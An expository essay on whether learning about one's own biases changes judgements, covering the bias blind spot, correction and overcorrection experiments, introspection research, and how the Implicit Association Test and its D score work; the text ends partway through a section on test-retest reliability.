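# Whether Awareness of One's Own Biases Changes Decisions

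## What knowing one's own biases means and how it could change a decision

Human judgement often goes wrong in a predictable direction. People let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it, read new evidence as support for what they already believed, and rate applicants from one social group below equally good applicants from another. Psychologists call these tendencies biases. Universities cover them in critical thinking courses, hospitals lecture young doctors about them, and companies hire trainers to make their staff less prejudiced. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) cites a 2017 McKinsey estimate that companies spend $8 billion a year on antibias training.

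Much of this teaching assumes that learning about a bias makes people show less of it. In *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, the philosophers Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) call this the intuitive approach. They observe that critical thinking textbooks name and define the biases, perhaps describe some of the experiments, and do little more, as if knowing about a bias were enough to reduce it.

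The case for the intuitive approach is that nobody can guard against a fault they have never heard of, and that if ignorance keeps biases going, information should weaken them. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year emergency doctors, Ginsburg (2025) says that research on teaching people about biases is mixed but tends to show a benefit.

Sceptics reply that ignorance was never the main obstacle. The psychologist Hal Arkes argued in 1981 that teaching people about their biases is "absolutely worthless" by itself, largely because people are oblivious to what influences their judgements. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield (2009) quote Arkes in *Giving Debiasing Away* but treat the matter as unsettled, since a short tutorial on a bias reduced it in some experiments and not in others. They also found little research on debiasing, which means any attempt to reduce bias in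 a person's judgements or decisions. A database search in June 2008 returned only 158 references on it, compared with 1,211 on cognitive bias. Kenyon and Beaulac mostly side with Arkes, and they share the psychologist Cynthia Frantz's worry that asking oneself "Am I being fair?" gives the bias another chance to operate and leaves the person surer of having been fair.

Only experiments can settle the factual part of this disagreement, but some of it arises because people on both sides use "bias" and "awareness" to mean several different things.

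### Bias and noise

A bias is a systematic error or tilt of judgement in one direction. Noise is unwanted random variation between judgements that should be the same. If three candidates all deserve 70, an assessor who gives them 64, 70 and 76 is noisy, and one who gives them 64, 65 and 66 is biased. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book *Noise* on Maria Shriver's website, makes the same distinction with target shooting. One team's shots all land off to the same side, another's scatter around the bull's-eye, and a third's are both off to one side and scattered. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote the book, told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" matters in the definition of noise. Some variation between judges is harmless or even welcome.

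If a candidate who deserves 70 gets 65, either assessor could have given that score, and nobody can tell which one did from the score itself. A bias shows only across many cases, but people decide one case at a time, which alone makes it hard to notice one's own bias.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a fall in discrimination, which can happen without anyone learning about their own bias. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, point out that the amount of discrimination depends on both the number of errors people make and the share that favours one group. For example, an admissions officer might make 40 mistakes a year, 30 in favour of group A and 10 in favour of group B, a surplus of 20 for group A. If the officer reads the files more carefully and makes only 20 mistakes, split 15 to 5, the surplus drops to 10, but three quarters of the mistakes still favour group A. If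 the officer still makes 40 mistakes but becomes less biased, so that they split 25 to 15, the surplus also drops to 10.

Writers differ on whether a bias has to be an error. Kenyon and Beaulac use the word neutrally, for any disposition to reach a particular kind of conclusion, and want to remove only the dispositions that cause trouble. Ballantyne (2015) holds in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that being biased carries a real risk of error without guaranteeing one. For example, a father judging his son's performance in a music contest may happen to be right despite his bias. Because a biased judgment can be correct, the definition should include "tilt" as well as "error".

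Research on bias covers both errors of reasoning and unequal treatment of social groups. Errors of reasoning can affect a judgement about anything. In anchoring, a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see what happened as inevitable and to overestimate how far one had expected it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for one's own view and to ignore or explain away the rest. Unequal treatment means giving people different scores, sentences or opportunities because of their race, sex or other group membership. It includes implicit bias, a tendency to favour or disfavour a group that shows in automatic responses and may differ from what the person says they believe.

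Many errors of reasoning can be checked against a right answer, but judgments of job applicants usually can't, so researchers need a comparison instead. Kang (2021), in *What Judges Can Do About Implicit Bias*, describes group bias as a departure from a chosen baseline, such as the attitude towards White people when measuring bias against other groups. Group bias is also harder to admit. Few people are troubled to learn that they anchored on a number, but being told that one treats Black applicants worse is an accusation. Findings about anchoring therefore can't be assumed to apply to hiring, or vice versa.

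### What "awareness" can refer to

A general awareness message is information that a bias exists in people at large or in a profession, and it includes nothing about the recipient. Most lectures and training videos are of this kind. Personal feedback is information about the recipient's own measured bias, as when a teacher learns that she has been giving one group lower marks for the same work. A person may also notice a bias while deciding a particular case, when they suspect that something irrelevant is distorting their judgement.

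A person can correct a biased judgement only if they notice the bias in it, and neither a message about bias nor feedback guarantees that they will. Kenyon and Beaulac observe that people can know that a bias is common and still believe themselves free of it. People can even accept that they are generally prone to it, yet think each time they consider the matter that they are judging fairly. The tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself is called the bias blind spot.

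Schmader and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who sincerely values diversity but also asks whether each candidate seems a "cultural fit". That question allows the manager's liking for similar people to influence the decision. The same manager might show no bias when deciding whether to promote a minority colleague who has already done well. Such a manager needs to know where bias affects their decisions, and a general message about unconscious prejudice may not include that information.

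Personal feedback is harder to dismiss as a fact about other people, but Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) say that people find it threatening to learn that their own actions are biased and often become defensive. A person who feels accused may put their effort into disputing the measurement instead of correcting the bias.

The finding that "training raised awareness" is therefore ambiguous. A questionnaire at the end of a session can show that people took in the message, but not that they will notice their biases three weeks later when they have forty applications to review.

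### From noticing to correcting

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what has to happen before awareness can improve a judgement. They were writing about "mental contamination", in which unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing leads to judgements, feelings or behaviour the person doesn't want. They argued that the person must notice the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it.

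*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the invented example of Ms. Green, a partner in a prestigious law firm who interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American attorney. She immediately finds him arrogant and less brilliant than she wants. She decides that her impression is accurate and argues against hiring him, but she wonders whether his race influenced her.

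Her first difficulty is noticing the bias. She has no record of how she formed the impression. An impression influenced by race feels the same to her as one that wasn't, so she can do little more than suspect bias through introspection.

Ms. Green also has to want to correct her judgement. She may be entirely opposed to racism and still see no reason to change it, because she thinks her biased judgement of Mr. Jones as arrogant is correct.

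If she does want to, she needs to know which way race moved her judgement and how far. She can perhaps make a fair guess at the direction, but the size is harder to estimate because she can't interview the same man again as a White candidate and compare her impressions.

Finally, she has to be able to make the change. She can alter a score on a form, but the impression behind it may remain when she speaks at the partners' meeting. Schmader and colleagues describe people who know about their bias and dislike it, but show it anyway because the situation demands too much of them at once. Their example is a White supervisor who mixes up the names of her two Asian employees during a presentation.

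Each step depends on the one before it. If people complete each of the four steps 75% of the time, given that they completed the previous ones, they complete all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a message can achieve its immediate aim and still leave most decisions unchanged. Doctors face much the same sequence. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020), a physician has to know the common biases, detect one, decide to intervene and then apply a remedy successfully, without becoming paralysed by the process.

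The model also helps explain the mixed experimental results. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about an influence on their judgement. Awareness removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. People who don't adjust may have failed to notice the bias, not cared enough to correct it, or been unable to, whereas people who adjust by the wrong amount have tried to correct the bias but misjudged its size.

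One set of those experiments concerned priming. If the idea of kindness is fresh in people's minds for some arbitrary reason, they typically rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise where the idea came from, they often rate the stranger as *less* kind than they would have without the priming.

The Econlib post suggests that economists might take a mixture of under- and overcorrection as evidence for human rationality, presumably because errors in both directions can cancel out. Correction of that sort turns bias into noise, which may improve the average but still leaves individual decisions wrong. For example, an applicant who gets 66 instead of 70 isn't helped when another applicant gets 74.

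### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty argue that people who can't observe the size of their bias rely on lay theories to decide how much to correct for it. Everybody has such theories about what distorts judgement, such as that we go easy on people we like, and people adjust by as much as they believe the distortion requires. Wegener and Petty call this the flexible correction model, because people can correct upwards, downwards or not at all depending on what they believe about the bias. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to the instructions that courts give to juries.

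People's theories about their own biases can be wrong, and *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes what happens when they correct for bias using a wrong theory. People who overestimate a bias will overcorrect and end up with the opposite one. Those who correct for a bias they don't have will create one, and those who mistake a bias's direction will make it worse.

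Their experiments used a speech in favour of making students at Ohio State University pass a comprehensive exam before graduation. In an interview beforehand, the speaker either criticized Ohio State's students or praised them over those of the rival University of Michigan. In the first experiment, with 120 students, the likeable speaker won more support for the exam, though the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. Other students were told, just before giving their opinion, not to let their feelings about the speaker influence it. Among them, the likeable speaker's advantage disappeared and even reversed slightly. The instruction didn't change how much more persuasive strong arguments were than weak ones, so correcting for a bias seems to be a separate activity from thinking carefully about the content.

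In the second experiment, some students had good reason to pay attention because the speech proposed introducing the exam the following year. Others read that it was ten years off and had to hold a seven-digit number in memory while they read. On a scale from −16 to +16, the distracted students rated the exam at 12.14 after the likeable speaker and 6.00 after the dislikeable one. The attentive students rated it at 9.00 and 8.43, so they had hardly any bias to remove. Other attentive students were told to judge without bias, and they corrected anyway, which left the dislikeable speaker more persuasive than the likeable one. The experiment had only 56 students across eight conditions, so it is better taken as a demonstration that this can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

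Partway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. The researchers analysed the sessions held after the game separately and found that the instruction had no effect on those students. Whether or not they had received it, the students reported trying about equally hard to ignore the speaker, and not very hard. They had the same information as the earlier students, but apparently they no longer wanted to be fair to a man with Michigan connections.

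People can also overcorrect when they discount a piece of information that proves irrelevant. In an experiment in *Overcorrection*, people compared two job candidates, each with two positive letters of recommendation. One candidate also had a negative letter, which later proved irrelevant. After discounting that letter, participants had the same information about both candidates, but they rated the one with the discounted letter higher.

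### The same adjustment in different hands

If a candidate is worth 70 points on some scale, and an assessor's bias takes 5 points off everyone from that candidate's group, the assessor gives 65 without correction. Correction means adjusting a judgement to offset a suspected bias, and overcorrection means adjusting so far that the error reverses. Whether the bias or either adjustment changes a *decision* depends on who else has applied, so the table compares the candidate with two possible rivals from another group, worth 68 and 72, whom the assessor scores accurately.

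| Assessor's bias | Adjustment | Score given | Error | Against a rival worth 68 | Against a rival worth 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | none | 65 | −5 | loses (wrong) | loses (right) |
| −5 | +2 | 67 | −3 | loses (wrong) | loses (right) |
| −5 | +5 | 70 | 0 | wins (right) | loses (right) |
| −5 | +10 | 75 | +5 | wins (right) | wins (wrong) |
| −5 | −5 | 60 | −10 | loses (wrong) | loses (right) |
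| none | none | 70 | 0 | wins (right) | loses (right) |
| none | +5 | 75 | +5 | wins (right) | wins (wrong) |

An adjustment of 2 points makes the score more accurate but changes neither decision. An adjustment of 10 points leaves an error as large as the original, but it disadvantages someone else. The 5-point adjustment that corrects the biased assessor's score would make an unbiased assessor's score wrong. In a 2007 footnote that a reader quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, the philosopher Jon Elster lists insufficient correction, unnecessary correction and overcorrection as traps people easily fall into, and concludes that deliberate attempts to debias one's own judgement have little value.

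The arithmetic doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose a company gives the same general awareness message to 100 assessors and all of them respond by adding 5 points. If 80 of them had the 5-point bias, the average error goes from −4 to +1. If only 50 had it, the average error goes from −2.5 to +2.5, which is just as large in the other direction. A general message works best where nearly everyone has the bias to about the same degree. Personal feedback could in principle do better because it would give each assessor their own figure, but only if the measurement is good enough to tell a bias of 5 from a bias of zero.

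### What different kinds of study can show

Comparing people's decisions before and after they learn about their biases can easily mislead. People who sign up for a course on bias may already be trying to change, and the pool of job applicants may differ from one year to the next. A randomised experiment addresses these problems by letting chance decide who gets the message. With enough people, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. The experiment is still limited by what the researchers chose to do and measure. Results from students rating invented candidates for twenty minutes may not apply to managers hiring real ones, and an experiment that measures only attitudes can't show whether decisions changed.

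Experiments at work are rare. According to Schmader and colleagues, less than 1% of research on reducing prejudice consists of experiments with adults in field settings.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as press coverage of bias in a profession, makes one group of people aware of their biases but not a comparable group. The researchers then compare how the two groups' decisions change. The decisions have real stakes, and the people making them usually don't know they are being studied. The comparison is the weak point, because if new rules or new staff arrived at about the same time as the press coverage, they may explain the change, and the researchers have to argue that they don't.

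A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the larger and more precise ones. It can detect an effect too small for any single study to establish, and it can show whether results differ between groups such as students and professionals. It can't correct flaws in the studies it combines. If researchers tend to publish only the experiments that worked, the average will be too high. The average can also hide differences between individuals. A mean change of zero might occur because everyone ignored the message, or because half the group's scores rose by 5 points and the other half's fell by 5.

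## How well people can see their own biases

After learning about a bias, the first step toward correcting it is noticing it in oneself. Psychologists have mostly studied this step by asking people how biased they think they are. This method is cheap and easy, but what the answers mean is very much open to dispute.

### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. The descriptions called each one an "effect" or "tendency" rather than a "bias". The students rated how much they believed they showed each one, and how much the average American did, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). Some rated themselves first and others rated the average American first. On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American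 6.75.

Stanford students may in fact be less biased than the average American, so the following year the researchers asked 30 students to compare themselves with the average student in their own class. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and the average student 5.85, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But this time the students couldn't all be right, since a class can't be less biased than its own average.

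The same survey asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. People find out when they miss a deadline, but they get no sign that they have judged an attractive person too kindly. Pronin and colleagues concluded that people underestimate their own biases when they can't notice themselves committing them.

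The researchers then asked 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport to compare themselves with the other travellers there that day. On a nine-point scale, the travellers rated themselves about half a point less prone to hard-to-notice biases, but no less prone to easily noticed ones. The hard-to-notice biases were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so the travellers may simply have denied having biases that sounded bad. The researchers couldn't tell whether the result came from embarrassment or from the difficulty of noticing the biases.

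Another experiment came closer to a bias lecture by describing a bias to students who had just shown it. Of 91 students who rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 thought their ratings were accurate or too modest, but if about half of the 91 were above average, at most 46 can have been right. Most of the students who had shown the bias therefore didn't recognise it in their own answers.

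In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. As expected, those with good scores usually thought the test more valid. When asked how much the scores had influenced these opinions, students rated the influence on their partner higher (4.30 out of 7) than the influence on themselves (3.57). Nearly all of the difference came from the successful students, who rated their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The students who had failed saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. Each student was also judging a partner who disagreed with them, so part of the apparent blindness to bias may be ordinary disagreement.

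These samples were small and came from one university and one airport. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the class survey and the trait-rating experiment with 969 participants, mostly American online workers. The gap between how people rated themselves and others was about one standard deviation (d = 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), slightly larger than the original 0.86. In the larger of the two tests of the trait-rating experiment, only 109 of 621 people (18%) admitted flattering themselves.

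One of their samples was 45 Hong Kong students who already knew about biases from their studies. They still rated themselves at 5.60 and the average student at their university at 6.35, so the knowledge clearly hadn't closed the gap. The sample is small and has no comparison group of students who hadn't studied biases, so we can't tell whether the knowledge narrowed it.

Contrary to one of the original findings, people in the larger samples also rated themselves as less prone than others to procrastination and the other visible shortcomings, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was still larger for biases, so the visibility of a fault seems to affect how people rate themselves on it.

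### Thoughts for oneself, behaviour for others

The usual explanation for why people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves is the introspection illusion, the belief that looking inward will reveal what shaped one's judgement. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, give the example of someone who finds a man called Rodger attractive and also thinks he speaks well. Asked whether his looks influenced that opinion, the person searches their memory, finds no trace of influence, and concludes there was none. When Joan praises Rodger's speaking, the same person can't search her memory. They see only that she is attracted to him and admires his speeches, so they conclude that her attraction influenced her opinion.

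Both judgements follow the available evidence, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so people who searched their own thoughts would find no sign of it whether or not they were biased. Apart from the wish to think well of oneself, Pronin (2007) identifies two main sources of the blind spot. One is this reliance on introspection, and the other is naive realism, people's conviction that they see the world as it is. Anyone with that conviction can readily explain disagreement by concluding that the other person must be biased.

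The introspection illusion also gives a reason for Frantz's worry about people who ask themselves whether they are being fair, because they look for bias where it is least likely to show.

The introspection illusion has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked people how they had reached their ratings of themselves and others. People said they had looked for thoughts and motives when judging themselves, and had relied more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, put similar questions to 404 people and found instead that they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though slightly less when judging themselves. Those who leaned more towards introspection for themselves had a slightly larger blind spot (a correlation of 0.11, where 0 is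 no relation and 1 a perfect one). Both studies relied on people's reports of how they had made a judgement, which the theory itself gives reason to distrust.

### Who has a large blind spot

Scopelliti and colleagues built a 14-item scale to measure how much less biased each person thinks they are than others. Respondents rate themselves and the average American on each of 14 biases from 1 to 7, and their score is the average American's rating minus their own, averaged across the biases. Among 661 online workers, the mean score was 1.48, and about 85% had scores reliably or nearly reliably above zero. Scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two tests eight days apart.

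High scorers were more likely than others to rate themselves above average at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as juggling, so the scores measure more than vanity. High scorers seem to judge themselves without thinking enough about how others would do.

They also took less advice. The researchers asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. Participants then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. On average, people who scored one standard deviation below the mean moved 22% of the way towards the advice, and those who scored one standard deviation above it moved 16%. The difference is modest, and both averages are low.

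In an experiment with 297 people, about half read a short article on the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when the situation would explain it. The article described the error, gave examples and recommended paying attention to situations. The other half read about something else, and everyone then answered nine questions designed to elicit the error. The article reduced errors overall but had no significant effect on people with blind spot scores above 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues infer that people who think themselves unbiased resist training.

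The regression results support a different reading. Each extra point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors among people who hadn't read the article, while those who had read it made roughly the same number of errors at every level of blind spot. High scorers therefore gained less from reading it, largely because they had fewer errors to remove. For this one error, people who thought themselves less biased than average may have been partly right.

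Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich compared people's blind spots with their self-reported scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and with several measures of reflective thinking. People with higher scores had slightly larger blind spots. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary of the results, the size of the blind spot was mostly unrelated to performance on the bias tasks, so the larger blind spots don't seem to reflect people actually being less biased.

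Later results on whether ability protects against the blind spot are mixed, though none suggests strong protection. Scopelliti and colleagues found a slightly smaller blind spot among people with higher maths scores and no clear relation with verbal scores. Mandel and colleagues tested people's ability directly instead of relying on remembered SAT scores, and in both of their experiments abler people had somewhat larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). In one experiment the abler participants rated themselves as less biased, while in the other they rated everyone else as more biased, so the same blind spot score can come from quite different beliefs.

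### Whether the gap shows a failure of self-knowledge

Mandel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection to the surveys. A typical item states that psychologists have found some tendency in people generally, then asks how much the average respondent shows it. A cooperative respondent will more or less repeat what they have just read. When asked about themselves, they have to rely on whatever else they know, because the general finding doesn't establish whether they have the tendency. A gap between the two ratings could therefore appear without anyone being deluded.

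Two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases tested whether the description of a bias drives people's ratings of others. If it does, most of those ratings should fall above the midpoint of the scale, and they should vary less than people's ratings of themselves. Both predictions held. In one experiment, 74% of people rated others above the midpoint on average, while 50% rated themselves above it. In the other, the figures were 78% and 62%.

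This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't vary the wording. Self-ratings would vary more anyway, since each person is rating someone different, while everyone is rating the same average respondent. And rating others high and oneself lower is just the definition of the blind spot. A better test would give some people the description without the claim that others show the tendency, and see whether the gap between their ratings of themselves and others disappears.

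Some older results also suggest that wording doesn't fully explain the gap. After their first survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions, partly to reduce the pressure to call others biased, and the gap remained. In the largest replication sample, participants rated other Americans about the same for biases (6.48) as for visible shortcomings such as procrastination (6.25), but rated themselves lower for biases (4.69) than for the shortcomings (5.52). If respondents were only repeating what they had read about others, they probably wouldn't admit more readily to the faults they can observe. Embarrassment could still explain part of this difference.

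The objection weakens the claim that the survey gap measures a failure of self-knowledge. A gap of one standard deviation may reflect a mix of ignorance of oneself, politeness towards the questioner and vanity, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Mandel and colleagues point out that training people to overcome the blind spot would be wasted effort if the questions themselves produced most of the gap.

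Comparing people's bias ratings with their behaviour is a better test of whether they know their own biases. Mandel and colleagues did this for six biases and found a relation only for the halo effect, where people with a larger blind spot were less biased. Each participant saw only one version of each task, which gives a crude measure of an individual's bias, so the lack of a relation for the other five is weak evidence that people have no idea how biased they are.

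### What people can report accurately

Other research suggests that people know more about their automatic reactions than the term "unconscious bias" implies. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict how they would score on Implicit Association Tests (IATs) for five social groups. These timed sorting tasks infer people's associations with a group from their reaction times. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though participants' stated opinions of the groups corresponded only weakly with their scores. The amount of explanation or practice participants received made little difference to their accuracy.

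People might be able to predict their own implicit bias scores without looking inward. Someone who knows that most people prefer one group could predict the same preference in themselves and often be right. Morris and Kurdi (2023) tested this possibility in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes: Large-Scale Investigations of Mechanism and Scope*, with 8,011 participants in eight studies and a much wider range of topics. People predicted their own scores far better than observers who knew only their demographic details. But accuracy varied widely between people and between topics, and people's stated attitudes accounted for much of their accuracy. Morris and Kurdi conclude that people probably combine some introspective access with inference from other things they know about themselves.

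People can also correct for some distortions in what they see. After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a stationary image seems to drift the other way. *Introspective Inference Counteracts Perceptual Distortion* (Mihali, Broeker and colleagues, 2023) found that people who knew about this illusion could compensate for it when judging which way an image was really moving, though they often overcompensated. This illusion is an easy case because people can feel it happening and know its direction.

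People may find it even easier to see how they choose between options. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, compared people's accounts of how they had chosen with the weights their choices implied, and found the accounts fairly accurate on average. But people choosing a film or a flat usually want to weigh its features, whereas a recruiter who doesn't want to weigh a candidate's race may do so without realizing it.

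These results contradict the introspection illusion less than they seem to. A hiring manager may correctly sense a slight unease with members of some group, and so predict their own IAT score well, but still believe that the unease played no part in rejecting a particular applicant. The manager can notice the feeling through introspection, but nobody can observe its effect on the decision in a single case.

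### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

If people judge others by their behaviour, they might recognise their own bias when they see their decisions from the outside. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested this by training algorithms on people's decisions. Participants rated rental listings or drivers from profiles that contained both useful information, such as user reviews, and details that should have been irrelevant, such as race, age or gender. They then judged how much the irrelevant details had influenced either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings.

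Participants saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own. In some of the experiments, the ratings labelled as the algorithm's were actually the participants' own. Participants still saw more bias in these, so the difference can't come from any distortion added by an algorithm. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* adds that the effect persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same decisions. It also appeared among people who belonged to the disadvantaged group.

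A general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the results well. When participants thought an algorithm had made the ratings, they attributed more influence to race but not to user reviews. They also saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other participants' decisions. People with the largest blind spots showed the biggest difference between the bias they saw in the algorithm and the bias they saw in themselves, which suggests that the survey scores measure more than a reaction to the wording of questions.

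This design avoids much of the trouble with the surveys because people judged a particular set of decisions, and in some cases exactly the same ones. It shows that people judge the same evidence more leniently when they think it is about themselves. It doesn't show which judgement was accurate, since a person could overestimate the bias in an algorithm or underestimate their own.

Participants were also more likely to correct ratings for bias when they thought an algorithm had made the ratings. But they were revising a finished set of decisions in which they could see the pattern, which is much easier than catching the same bias while judging the next applicant.

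## How the Implicit Association Test works

Researchers must measure people's bias before they can give them feedback on it. For bias between social groups, they mostly use the Implicit Association Test (IAT). It had featured in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles by the time Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) published *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. Anyone can take it online at Project Implicit, a non-profit that shows visitors their results and shares the anonymised data with researchers.

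### Sorting names and words

Names and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the test-taker sorts each into its category as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key. The test includes no questions about the test-taker's opinions. The table shows a race version with first names, using the seven blocks that Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) describe in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*.

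| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White names | Black names |
| 2 | 20 | good words | bad words |
| 3 | 20 | White names and good words | Black names and bad words |
| 4 | 40 | White names and good words | Black names and bad words |
| 5 | 40 | Black names | White names |
| 6 | 20 | Black names and good words | White names and bad words |
| 7 | 40 | Black names and good words | White names and bad words |

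In blocks 3 and 4, the test-taker presses the left key for the name "Katie" and the word "happy", and the right key for "Latisha" and "poison". In blocks 6 and 7, "Latisha" shares a key with "happy", and "Katie" with "poison". Half of the test-takers get the two pairings in the opposite order. The score depends on how much faster a person sorts with one pairing than with the other.

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), who introduced the test in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, explain it with a thought experiment. Saying "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female one is easy. Most people would have to slow down to avoid mistakes if they instead had to say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names, because they already associate male faces with male names. Similarly, when two associated categories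 share a key on the IAT, a person can follow one rule instead of two. Researchers therefore infer from the faster pairing which categories that person associates.

In the first experiment, students sorted faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did, as expected. In a later one, 26 White students at the University of Washington sorted Black and White names. On average they took 179 milliseconds longer per response when Black names shared a key with pleasant words, and 25 of the 26 had scores that favoured White people. The gap between how they sorted and what they said about their attitudes depended partly on the questionnaire. On one, 19 students rated the two groups equally or rated Black people higher. On another, which asked how warmly they felt towards each group, the students reported a mild preference for White people, of about 9 points on a 100-point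 scale.

An IAT score is always a comparison between two groups, so someone who likes both but likes one slightly more can get the same score as someone who dislikes one of them.

### From reaction times to a label

Researchers now mostly use the D score, which Greenwald and colleagues chose in 2003 after trying out many scoring methods on tests that visitors had taken on their website. The calculation goes like this:

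1. Take the responses from blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7, and drop any slower than 10 seconds. Drop the whole test if more than 10% of the responses took less than 300 milliseconds, since that person was probably pressing keys without reading.
2. For each block, average the times of the correct responses.
3. Work out the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for all the responses in blocks 3 and 6 together. Do the same for blocks 4 and 7.
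4. Replace the time of each wrong response with its block's average from step 2 plus 600 milliseconds. (Some versions make people correct their mistakes, and then the time until the correct key press already includes a penalty.)
5. Average each block again with the penalties included. Subtract block 3 from block 6, and block 4 from block 7.
6. Divide each difference by its standard deviation from step 3. The average of the two results is the D score.

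Suppose Anna takes the race test and produces these invented times, in milliseconds:

| Block | Good words share a key with | Average when correct | Errors | Average with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | White names | 810 | 1 of 20 | 840 |
| 6 | Black names | 900 | 2 of 20 | 960 |
| 4 | White names | 720 | 2 of 40 | 750 |
| 7 | Black names | 820 | 4 of 40 | 880 |

The differences are 120 and 130 milliseconds. If the standard deviations are 300 and 250, the two results are 120/300 = 0.40 and 130/250 = 0.52, and Anna's D score is their average, 0.46.

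Scores can range from −2 to 2, and in the race test a positive score conventionally means a preference for White people. According to Cummins and Hussey (2026) in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Project Implicit has labelled a preference "slight" from 0.15, "moderate" from 0.35 and "strong" from 0.65. Anna would therefore read that she had a moderate automatic preference for White people over Black people. They add that the site has recently changed its feedback to avoid such judgements, although Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions* still explains the three labels.

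The division in step 6 adjusts for slower people's tendency to have larger gaps. Someone who takes twice as long over everything may show twice the difference without having a stronger association. Under the older scoring methods, slower people tended to get more extreme scores (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30, averaged over four tests). The new method nearly eliminated this relation.

A drawback is that Anna's label now depends on how steadily she responds. If her differences were still 120 and 130 milliseconds but her responses were more erratic, with standard deviations of 400 and 350, her score would be 0.34 and her preference "slight". With standard deviations of 200 and 170, it would be 0.68, or "strong". A person who took exactly 700 milliseconds every time with one pairing and 710 with the other would get about the highest possible score for a difference of a hundredth of a second. Blanton,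 Jaccard and Burrows prove in *Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* that without a fair amount of random noise in the responses, everyone would get an extreme score. They conclude that nobody should use the D score for formal assessments. Real people are never that steady, but some are steadier than others, and a tired or distracted person can get a lower score just because their responses are more erratic.

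Blanton and Jaccard raised another problem with the labels in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*. A psychological scale can be good for testing theories without showing where a person truly stands on what it measures. Project Implicit says it chose its words from scientific conventions for describing the size of an effect. "Strong" therefore describes a large difference in sorting speed, which doesn't by itself show that the person strongly prefers one group.

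### How much one person's score can change

When people take the same IAT twice, their two scores correlate at 0.50 on average across the 58 studies cited in Greenwald and colleagues' 2021 recommendations. Different parts of the test agree more closely within a single sitting, with an average internal consistency of 0.80. So the test measures something that holds steady during one sitting but has partly changed by the next. For the race test, *Interpreting discrepancies between Self-Perceptions and IAT scores* (2022), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, puts the retest correlation between 0.2 and 0.5.

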